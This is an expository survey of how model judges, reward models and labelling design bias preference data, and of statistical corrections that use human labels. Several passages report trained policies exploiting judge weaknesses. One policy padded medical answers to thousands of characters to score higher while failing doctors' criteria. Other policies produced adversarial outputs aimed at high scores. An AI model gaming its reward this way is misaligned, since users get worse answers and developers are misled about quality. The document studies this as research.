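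### Five versions of a human labelling task

These three cases are derivations, and each relevant experiment tests only part of the chain from question to policy. One of the earliest is the tweet-labelling experiment that Reiter and colleagues later repeated with language models. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of the labelling form. Version A put both labels, hate speech and offensive language, on one screen. Versions B and C asked about them on separate screens, in opposite orders. In versions D and E, people answered one question for all their tweets, up to 50, before starting the other.

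People labelled 51.6% of tweets offensive in version A and between 54.4% and 59.0% in the others. The share labelled hate speech ranged from 26.8% in version A to 33.5% in version D, where the hate speech question came first. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, separately on each version's labels, using ten random seeds. They tested the classifiers on 750 other tweets with labels from all five versions.

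Classifiers trained on version A identified offensive language least accurately. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets, was 0.772, compared with 0.792 to 0.802 for the others. Some of this difference probably comes from a stricter threshold for calling a tweet offensive, which would cancel out in a preference label. ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen offensive tweet above an inoffensive one, is a better guide because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. It was 0.846 for version A and 0.857 to 0.866 for the others. This gap is smaller but still suggests that the form of the question also affected how the classifiers ranked tweets. For hate speech, version A had the highest ROC-AUC by a small margin.

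Training also averaged out much of the disagreement between people. For offensive language, the majority labels from versions B to E agreed with each other at 0.70 to 0.74 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale similar to kappa, while the classifiers trained on those labels agreed at 0.86 to 0.90. Version A's classifier still differed, agreeing with the others at only 0.68 to 0.75. Hate-speech classifiers showed no such split. The form of a question can therefore affect a model trained on the answers, though the labellers here were people and the models were classifiers.

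### What reward models learn to like

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied the next step, from labels to reward models. They tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they took responses to 100 questions and had a language model exaggerate that feature. Because rewriting can change other things too, they then had the model rewrite the exaggerated version to remove the feature, and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

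The researchers tested four open reward models, all trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs, and three proprietary model judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people did in 20.9%. Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. They chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people mostly agreed with them. The model judges chose the more flattering response in about 75–85% of pairs, and people did in about 50%. With 100 pairs per feature, each human percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points.

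Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in a sample of 2,500 training pairs. When only one response had a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Reward models could have learned to favour both features from these labels. The same explanation doesn't fit length or vagueness. The reward models preferred longer responses, but the longer response was chosen in only about 46% of the training pairs. They also preferred vague responses in about 61% of the test pairs, although when exactly one response in a training pair was vague, it was chosen about 4% of the time.

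These two preferences may come from the language models that developers built the reward models on, or from features that correlate with length and vagueness in the training data. In either case, a reward model can favour a feature that its labels don't, so checking the labels can't replace testing the reward model itself.

To correct the preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues made new training pairs by taking pairs in which neither response had the feature, adding it to the rejected response, and keeping the original winner. In the formula, these pairs have a positive Δ and a negative Δφ, so the reward model learns from them that the feature doesn't make up for lower quality. After this training, the average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on a general benchmark hardly changed.

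The correction worked much better for some features than others. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models had not favoured these features more than people did and the extra training overcorrected. The researchers trained no policies, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy would behave better or exploit another feature.

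### From a biased reward to biased behaviour

Shapira and colleagues studied how a reward for agreeing with users affects behaviour. They showed that such a reward can come only from pairs in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels, the average log-odds on these pairs determine whether the reward model favours agreement.

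This average can differ from what a simple count of winners suggests. Suppose labellers prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time on nine out of ten such pairs, but only 1% of the time on the tenth, where the user's mistake is dangerous. The average log-odds are

0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) = −0.09,

so the reward model slightly favours correction on average. A developer who counts only how often each kind of response wins can therefore get the direction of the bias wrong.

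To test whether the reward predicts behaviour, the researchers added a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had another model generate several responses to each question and picked the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses increased agreement with the user's mistake on questions where agreeing responses had scored higher, and reduced it on the rest. This method measures the link between reward and behaviour that the policy formula describes, although it doesn't train a policy.

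### One judge, asked in two ways

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change how the judge is asked and then train a policy under each version. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, did this with two policies of fewer than two billion parameters each and two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B. The policies learned to answer medical or scientific questions through GRPO, with eight responses per question. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then scored their answers against rubrics on four test sets. This gave 16 comparisons for each change, one for every combination of policy, judge and test set.

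In the first, the judge either marked each criterion true or false or scored it from 0 to 10. Policies trained on the 0–10 scores did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, which could easily be chance. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, they did better in seven of eight, mostly by small margins, even though that judge was less accurate on the longer scale. One likely reason is that the 0–10 scores produced fewer ties in every setting, so more groups of responses gave the policy a training signal. This supports the idea that a pass mark can discard information a policy could have used.

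The order of the judge's output also mattered. In 12 of 16 settings, the policy did best when the judge gave its verdict before its explanation, rather than after it or without one. The largest differences involved the smaller judge. The Qwen2.5-1.5B policy scored 0.302 on one science test when the explanation came first and 0.346 when the verdict did, and repeated runs varied by only 0.002 to 0.003. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation that then biases its verdict.

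Policies trained with a judge that marked all the criteria in a single call did better than those trained with separate calls in only 6 of 16 comparisons. In a single call, the smaller judge marked criteria as met more often, especially those in the early and middle parts of the list. If many of these extra marks are wrong, the early criteria distinguish less well between good and bad responses, so the policy gains less reward from satisfying them. A developer who lists accuracy first and tone last could then train mainly for tone. The experiment didn't test this, because it measured the policies' overall scores and not which criteria they had learned to satisfy.

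### When separate criteria reward padding

An overall score can also hide a change for the worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used the same judge and the same medical criteria to train several versions of Qwen3-4B. For one version, the judge marked each criterion separately and the researchers added up the results. For another, the judge read the whole list and gave one score. For a third, the criteria were grouped, and a group counted only if the response met every criterion in it.

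The researchers measured *coverage*, the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training, and *appropriateness*, the score on separate criteria written by doctors. One of the doctors' criteria was whether the answer stated clearly that a patient needed emergency care.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
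| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Adding up separate criteria improved coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained policy wrote answers about four times as long as before. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", its answer ran to almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case.

Tests on the starting model's answers help explain why. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward from separate criteria by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing alone changed the reward by about 1 point. When the criteria were grouped, mentioning an item no longer raised the reward. The form of the question had therefore created a feature bias towards mentioning relevant items, which the policy learned to exploit.

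Length alone doesn't explain the result. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness barely changed, at 27.1. The main runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so nothing limited how far the policy could move to increase its reward. Adding a penalty of β = 0.04 brought appropriateness back towards its original level. Coverage and length also returned to their starting points, as expected from the policy formula, so the penalty held back useful changes as well as harmful ones.

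The form of the reward explains only part of the drop in appropriateness, since even the best of these versions left it far below that of the starting model. Training on separate criteria lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. All of these scores come from model judges. When two judges compared medical answers without a rubric, one preferred the starting model to the policy trained on separate criteria in 66% of pairs, and the other did in 94%.

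This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that judging criteria separately usually produced slightly better policies. But their single-call judge also gave a verdict on every criterion, and they added the verdicts up. The judge that did better here gave one score for the whole response. Zhang and colleagues also tested their policies with rubrics similar to those used in training. That test is similar to the coverage score here, which rose while appropriateness fell, so their experiment could have missed the same problem.

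### Isolating a bias the policy has inherited

A policy changes during training for many reasons, so it is hard to tell which changes came from a bias in the judge. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses pairs of training runs to isolate those changes. Both runs start from the same model and use the same prompts, but the judges' instructions differ in an irrelevant way. For example, one judge is told that it loves elephants, and the other that it loves a different animal.

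After 80 training steps, the researchers measure how strongly each policy prefers the first animal to the second. The transfer is half the difference between the two runs' changes in this preference. If the preference rises by 0.7 in one run and 0.3 in the other, the transfer is 0.2, and the rise that both runs share cancels out. The researchers report that such traits pass from a judge to a policy through the judge's scores. They distinguish a shift in the policy's probabilities from a change in the answers it writes, since the probabilities can shift without changing the answers.

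Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that rewording a judge's rubric can also shift the behaviour of trained policies, even when the new wording passes validation. Policies may learn to exploit weaknesses in a judge that nobody was looking for. In preliminary experiments for *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with model judges tended to produce adversarial outputs aimed at high scores, so the researchers added a rule against them.

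None of these training experiments varied the order of the two responses in a pair. The formula predicts that random order weakens the reward without favouring a type of response, and that a fixed order makes the policy imitate whichever model came first, but these predictions are untested. To test them, a developer could label the same pairs twice with the same judge, once in random order and once with one model's responses always first, and train a policy on each set of labels. If the formula is right, the policy trained on the fixed-order labels should write more like the model that came first, and the difference between the two policies should grow as β gets smaller.

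## Can a small set of human labels correct the rest?

Survey statisticians often take a cheap, less accurate measurement of everyone in a sample and an accurate one of only a few. Suppose a health survey asks 10,000 people what they weigh, and their answers average 74 kg. Interviewers then weigh a random 500 of them and find that they are on average 2 kg heavier than they said. Adding this difference gives an estimated average of 76 kg for the whole sample. This procedure, called *double sampling*, works whatever the reason for the wrong answers.

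A developer can do the same with preference labels by having a judge label every pair and people label a random subset. If a label is 1 when response A wins and 0 when B wins, then

corrected average = average AI label on all pairs + average of (human label − AI label) on the subset.

### Correcting a win rate

Suppose a judge prefers a new policy's response to an old one's in 60% of pairs. On the pairs that people have also labelled, the judge picks the new policy in 90% of the cases where people prefer it (its *sensitivity*) and the old policy in 70% of the cases where people prefer the old one (its *specificity*). The judge is therefore biased towards the new policy, perhaps because the new responses are longer.

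Epidemiologists use the Rogan-Gladen correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and it applies here too. If people prefer the new policy in a share θ of pairs, the judge will pick it in a share 0.90θ + 0.30(1 − θ). Setting this equal to 0.60 and solving for θ gives

θ = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%.

The new policy has no advantage. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the same two error rates in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* to show that the direction of the mistake depends on the true win rate. This judge overstates win rates below 75% and understates those above it.

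The correction changes only the average. In this example, the judge wrongly favours the new policy in 15% of pairs and the old one in 5%. The same 20% of labels are still wrong after the correction, so a developer who trains on them trains on the same mistakes. In a real case from *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checking whether recommended items were in a catalogue made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other. Most of these errors cancelled out, so the overall rate moved by only 4 percentage points.

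Double sampling would also give 50% here, since the judge's average on a random subset is 10 points too high. The two methods give different estimates when the human labels come from a different comparison, such as an earlier one that the newer policy won 80% of the time. With the same error rates, the judge's labels would have given 78% there, so double sampling would add 2 points and estimate 62%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 50% if the judge's sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

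A judge's error rates can differ greatly between the models it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates, using the Rogan-Gladen formula, widened this false deficit to 33.0 points. The formula divides the raw difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. A form of double sampling that used known answers for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

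### How much the judge adds to the human labels

A developer with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the human win rate. In the example, where the true rate is 50%, the methods have the following 95% margins of error, assuming unlimited AI labels and a random subset:

| Method | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±8.9 |
| Double sampling | ±6.0 |
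| Double sampling, AI labels given their best weight | ±5.5 |

Rogan-Gladen does worse than the human labels alone because dividing by 0.60 magnifies every error in the measured sensitivity and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous chatbot answers. The correction removed most of the bias from the win rates, but no judge was accurate enough to make the corrected rate more precise than human labels alone. For that, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

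Corrections based on very few human labels can produce impossible values. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one estimate of specificity used only three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it fell below zero.

### Putting the correction into the training loss

To correct a policy or a reward model, the developer can apply double sampling to the training loss instead of the win rate:

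corrected loss = average loss with AI labels on all pairs + average of (loss with human label − loss with AI label) on the subset.

If the subset is random, the two AI terms cancel on average, which leaves the loss that human labels would have given on every pair. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, prove this for DPO and apply it to image generators. They also show that the corrected loss is equivalent to ordinary training with altered labels. A pair without a human label keeps its AI label. A pair with one gets

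AI label + k × (human label − AI label),

where k is the total number of pairs divided by the number with human labels. If people label a fifth of the pairs, k is 5. When the judge chose B (0) and the person chose A (1), the new label is 5. In the opposite case it is −4, and when they agree it doesn't change.

These strange labels can remove a feature bias. For example, a judge might pick the longer response in 60% of 1,000 equally good pairs, where people would pick it in 50%. If a label of 1 means the longer response was preferred, the human labels on a random 200 pairs are 0.1 lower on average than the judge's. Multiplying these differences by 5 lowers the average label across all 1,000 pairs from 0.6 to 0.5. A reward model that treats length the same way in every pair then learns no advantage for length, instead of an advantage of 0.41. Most of the wrong labels are still in the dataset,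 but the corrected pairs offset their overall lean toward longer responses.

Unlike an ordinary soft label, a label of 5 sets no target for the gap between the two rewards. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a model flexible enough to memorise the human-labelled pairs could keep lowering it without learning anything about length.

### The 2026 framework and its experiments

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same corrected loss for language models. Its method, debiased DPO, also weights each human-labelled pair to account for the human labels having been collected on a different model's responses. The weight is the probability that the model that generated the AI-labelled responses would write that pair, divided by the probability that the model that generated the human-labelled responses would.

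The guarantee limits how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. It assumes that the policy can represent the best reward function, that rewards are bounded, that the policy isn't too flexible, and that no weight is extreme. Part of the limit grows with √(ν/n), where n is the number of human labels and ν is the share of pairs on which the judge and people disagree. Halving the disagreement therefore halves the number of human labels needed to keep that part the same. A weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the limit looser.

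In most of the experiments, Xia and colleagues made "AI labels" by flipping 40% of the correct labels at random, then restored the correct label for 20% of the pairs. They compared debiased DPO with ordinary DPO trained on the mixed labels and with DPO trained on a full set of correct labels. The win rates in the table are comparable only within a row because the opponents and evaluators differ between rows.

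| Task and source of AI labels | Mixed labels | Debiased | All correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, a weaker model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The first three rows mainly test recovery from noise. Flipping 40% of labels at random shrinks a true reward gap of 1 to about 0.18 but, unlike a biased judge, doesn't favour any kind of response. The last row is closer to a test of a biased judge, because its AI labels came from the small Qwen3-1.7B, which agreed with the reference labels on only 62% of pairs. In that row the correction closed 60% of the distance between the mixed and the correct labels, compared with 77–92% in the others.

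The correct labels often came from a model too. People supplied them in the second and third rows, but GPT-4o-mini took the human labeller's place on film reviews. Qwen3-30B did the same in the last row, where it also judged the final policies, so that row shows that a few labels from a stronger model can correct many from a weaker one.

Xia and colleagues' second method, debiased IPO, directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to the starting model's. It does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, and in theory no standard estimator has a smaller error when data are plentiful. It has to generate new responses throughout training, so the researchers used a model in place of the human labeller in every test. For summaries and dialogue, they first gave this role to Qwen3-1.7B, which had been the poor labeller in the tests of debiased DPO. In a later test, gpt-oss-20b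 replaced the human and Qwen3-30B was the flawed labeller. Debiased IPO won 79.0% of comparisons in that test, against 77.6% without the correction and 84.3% when all labels were correct. When the policies generated responses more randomly, a simpler uncorrected method won 74.6%, against 67.8% for debiased IPO.

None of these comparisons includes a policy trained only on the 20% of pairs with correct labels, so they can't show whether the AI labels helped. Pham and colleagues included such a baseline in their experiments on image generators. People had labelled 25% of the pairs, and a vision-language model that agreed with people about 80% of the time labelled the rest. For the larger generator on one dataset, an automatic preference score was 22.57 after training on the human labels alone, 22.61 on the mixture of human and AI labels, 22.83 with the correction, and 22.84 with human labels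 on every pair. On a second dataset, all four results were within 0.1 of each other.

In another experiment, the number of human labels stayed at about 1,200 while the number of AI labels rose from 3,000 to 98,000. Without the correction for the AI judge's bias, the smaller generator's score peaked at 8,000 AI labels and then declined. With the correction, the score stayed about level, so the extra AI labels still added little.

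### Accepting some bias to reduce the noise

More AI labels can't make up for a shortage of human ones. In the win-rate example, the margin stays at ±5.5 points however many pairs the judge labels, because the 200 human labels limit how precisely its bias can be estimated. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a similar limit applies to each step of training with any correction of this kind, except in a special case where human and AI labels would change the model in proportion.

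They propose correcting only part of the bias. A weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to remove, and the best value is

a = B² / (B² + V),

where B is the judge's bias and V is the variance left by the best full correction. In the win-rate example, B is 0.10. With 200 human labels V is about 0.0008, so a is 0.93 and the developer should correct almost fully. With 20 labels V is ten times larger and a falls to 0.56.

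Frankel and colleagues report that their method gave better results than full correction when human labels were scarce, in tests on reward models, DPO and GRPO with language models of up to three billion parameters. But the formula treats bias and noise as equally harmful at each step, even though noise from the choice of training batch partly averages out over many steps and bias does not. They also describe a version that gradually removes the remaining bias.

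### Which pairs people should label

All of these corrections depend on how the developer chooses the subset. If people label only the pairs where the judge's confidence was low, the average difference between their labels and the judge's applies only to those pairs, and adding it to the whole dataset would overcorrect the high-confidence verdicts. A developer can still label some kinds of pair more often than others if they record each pair's chance of selection and divide its correction by that chance, as survey statisticians do when they oversample a small group.

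Selecting which pairs the judge labels can also introduce bias. Suppose a judge overrates long answers to coding questions by 10 points and underrates long answers to requests for advice by 10 points. In a human-labelled set with equal numbers of each, the errors cancel and the judge appears to have no length bias. In a batch that is 80% coding, it favours long answers by 6 points on average. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in active learning, where developers collect labels for the pairs they expect to be most informative. The paper's method prefers pairs that help to separate what people want from what the judge favours. Across 17 judges on Chatbot Arena data, it reduced an estimate of the harm to the resulting policy by 29.1%, compared with a similar method that ignored the judge's bias when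 choosing pairs.

Training also changes the responses. Human labels on a starting model's short answers are weak evidence of how a judge will treat the much longer ones that a policy may learn to write. Xia and colleagues' weights are meant to handle such differences, but they can become enormous. If one model gives each word of a 100-word response a probability 5% higher than another model does, the ratio for the whole response is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, and for two such responses it is about 17,000. A single human label would then dominate the correction. The weights can't help if the human data contain no responses of the new kind. The debiased DPO experiments didn't test the weights, because the human-labelled pairs were a random subset of the AI-labelled ones.

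### Separating self-preference from quality

Human labels can also measure one suspected bias, which a developer can then subtract from individual scores. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, did this for judges that may favour their own writing. A judge that gives its own responses the highest scores could be biased, or it could simply write the best responses. Comparing its scores with human ones is not enough either, because some judges are more lenient with everybody. Their method fits a regression in which

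judge's score = leniency + b × human score + g × (own response) + f × (same family) + error.

Each term in brackets is 1 when its description is true and 0 otherwise, and another term accounts for differences between the qualities being scored. g is how much higher a judge scores its own response than an equally good one from an unrelated model. In an invented example from the paper, b is 0.8, g is 0.25 and leniency is zero. A response with a human score of 0.5 gets 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

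Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored all 5,364 responses on six qualities, such as completeness and helpfulness. Three trained people also scored each response. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, and GPT and Claude judges favoured responses from other models in their family. Llama 3 8B scored its own responses more harshly. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about 0.02, roughly the size of the self-preference, and most average scores were between 0.90 and 1. The judgments date from November 2024, so the numbers don't describe current judges.

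For preference labels, the extra credit matters when the judge wrote one response in a pair. Subtracting g from that response's score can change the label, which Rogan-Gladen never does. The accuracy of this correction depends on the human scores, but the three raters' chance-corrected agreement averaged just 0.28, partly because most responses scored highly. If human scores miss some real differences in quality, the regression can count a judge's better writing as favouritism. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they controlled for length and when they replaced the human scores with those of other model families.

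### When the human labels are biased

Every correction so far moves AI labels towards human ones, but human labels also depend on how the question is asked, as Kern and colleagues found when they varied their tweet-labelling form. If people favour the first response and always see the new policy's response first, the corrected labels will favour the new policy too. If people and the judge both favour longer responses by 5 points, this bias creates no difference between their labels, so the correction doesn't remove it.

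The labelling form can also hide the judge's errors. The form used in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the judge's verdict to the people checking it, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls them towards that verdict. If a judge's win rates are 10 points too high, and people go along with its verdict in a third of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, the human labels will reveal a bias of only 6.7 points.

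Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that people agree or have some rule for settling disagreements, and they treat the resulting answer as the truth. Survey researchers have long disputed whether opinions have a true value. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many Americans gave different answers when interviewers repeated the same policy questions two years later, and he concluded that many of them had no real opinion. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that most people did have stable opinions, but vague questions measured them badly. In 1992, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that people hold many conflicting considerations and answer from whichever come to mind, so they form their answers partly in response to the question.

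The dispute affects what a correction should aim for. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A when a form asks about helpfulness first, and 52% do when it asks about accuracy first. On Achen's view, both figures are imperfect measurements of one underlying preference, and averaging over more people, occasions and forms should give a better estimate of it. On Zaller and Feldman's view, each figure may be right for its own question, and a developer who averages them is choosing a third target.

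Xia and colleagues define their target as the probability that a human evaluator prefers one response to another. This doesn't require anyone to have a fixed preference, but the probability isn't defined until the developer decides whom to ask and what to ask them. Whether a response contains an arithmetic error, however, doesn't depend on those choices. If most labellers overlook an error, correcting the judge towards their labels would make it less accurate, and the developer would do better to check the calculation.

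## How should a labelling run be designed?

Human labels can correct a dataset after a judge has produced it, but survey organisations try to find problems earlier by running a pilot. Before paying for the full survey, they give the questionnaire to a small sample, often in several versions, and see how much the answers change. Pilots are even more useful with a model judge, because one judge can answer every version of every question.

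*Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) sets out standards for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). As Reiter and colleagues summarise them, researchers should check validity (whether labels capture the intended concept), performance (whether they match a benchmark), reliability (whether the same prompt gives the same labels again) and sensitivity (whether other reasonable prompts give the same labels). A developer who runs one prompt twice and compares the results with human labels has checked reliability and performance, but not sensitivity.

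### Forecasting precision from a pilot

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing shows how to use a pilot to forecast the precision of a larger run. His model treats each score as a sum of contributions from the item, the prompt wording, the temperature, the judge, and random variation between calls. It also includes interactions, such as a judge being unusually strict about one item. Without the interactions and temperature, the variance of an average score is

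σ²_item/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_judge/M + σ²_noise/(N × V × M × R),

for N items, V prompt wordings, M judges and R repeats of each call. Adding items shrinks only the terms that contain N. The error from using one particular judge and one wording stays the same size, while the usual confidence interval, which ignores it, keeps getting narrower. Messing tested this on human comparisons of chatbot answers. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average of all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

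His safety example used 36 prompts and responses from four models. The judges rated 94% of the items safe, so most of their disagreement was about a few borderline cases. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, while prompt wording had almost no average effect (less than 0.5%). But another 12.4% came from wordings that affected the judges differently, so a wording can still change a particular judge's ratings.

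Messing then compared possible designs. Three prompts with three judges would reduce the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only another 5%.

These figures are for an average safety score. They probably overstate how much extra judges improve preference labels, because a judge's general strictness cancels out when it compares two responses. Messing's results on 4,676 chatbot comparisons fit this. Averaging over three judges and five prompts raised agreement with human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges gave scores, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared the responses directly.

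### Wording and format

Reiter and colleagues found much larger effects than Messing because they changed the format of the task. Messing only paraphrased the instructions, keeping the rubric, answer format and scoring method fixed. For offensive language, changing the format moved Reiter and colleagues' estimates more than changing the model did (standard deviations of 5.6 and 3.3 percentage points, respectively). For hate speech, changing the model moved the estimates slightly more (6.9 points, compared with 5.7 for format).

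Leaving out a format instruction can affect results far more than rewording a prompt. In one of Messing's tests, models answered multiple-choice questions under four wordings, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before giving an answer. Messing excluded this prompt, but counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. That increase mostly reflects a failure to produce readable answers. In Reiter and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the labels were usable, so the design effects reflect real changes of verdict.

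*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that paraphrased prompts produced different labels on tasks that depend more on interpretation than on facts, as many preference judgments do. A pilot should therefore vary the format first and include at least one paraphrase for each judge. Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs on the same items, but note that two designs can reveal a problem without showing its full range.

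### Errors that several judges share

Since the choice of judge matters so much, a developer might combine several. This reduces errors that differ between judges but not a bias that they share. If every judge adds 0.5 to the score of the longer response, their average also adds 0.5, however many judges there are.

Majority voting can strengthen a shared bias. Each of these judges picks the longer of two equally good responses with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62. If their other errors are independent, a majority vote of three judges picks the longer response 68% of the time, and a majority vote of nine picks it 78%.

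Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes on preference pairs. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation ρ, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges, in the sense that its average error rate varies by the same amount. They made ten judges from five small open-weight models, each with two prompt styles. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ.

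Stronger judges were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce this overlap. The average error correlation was 0.42 among frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent but its labels worse. Errors by small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of frontier judges, but a mixed panel of eleven was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone.

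Judges can also share a bias towards a particular label. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel in which all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In about half of these cases, the judges wrongly chose "contradiction". Agreement between judges can't reveal such a mistake, so a pilot also needs human labels or items with known answers.

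### What happened when one study compared the remedies

Most researchers test one remedy at a time, but *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt, on five judge models. One strategy was judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts conflicted. Another was reasoning step by step before the verdict, and a "combined" strategy used both of these plus a detailed rubric. The experiments ran from April to June 2025, so the judge models are now old.

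The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference label on 400 ordinary chatbot comparisons from MT-Bench and about 200 comparisons from LLMBar. In the LLMBar comparisons, one response is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, both orders | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, both orders | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
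| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 81.0 |

The combined strategy gave Claude and Flash their best results on MT-Bench. Flash did about as well as Claude at roughly a fifteenth of the cost, so writing a careful prompt can be better value than spending more on the judge. Reasoning alone never lowered agreement on either set, and it raised Claude's agreement from 74% to 87% on LLMBar.

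Asking in both orders lowered every judge's agreement on LLMBar, and Soumik advises against it for such data. But much of this drop comes from how he scored ties. LLMBar has no ties, so recording one is always a mistake, whereas people called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties. When a judge's verdict on an LLMBar pair changes with the order, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. A single query is therefore scored as correct about half the time, while asking in both orders produces a tie, which is always scored as wrong. In training, the correct and incorrect verdicts would push the reward model in opposite directions, so replacing them with ties loses little. His advice therefore makes more sense for a benchmark than for a preference dataset.

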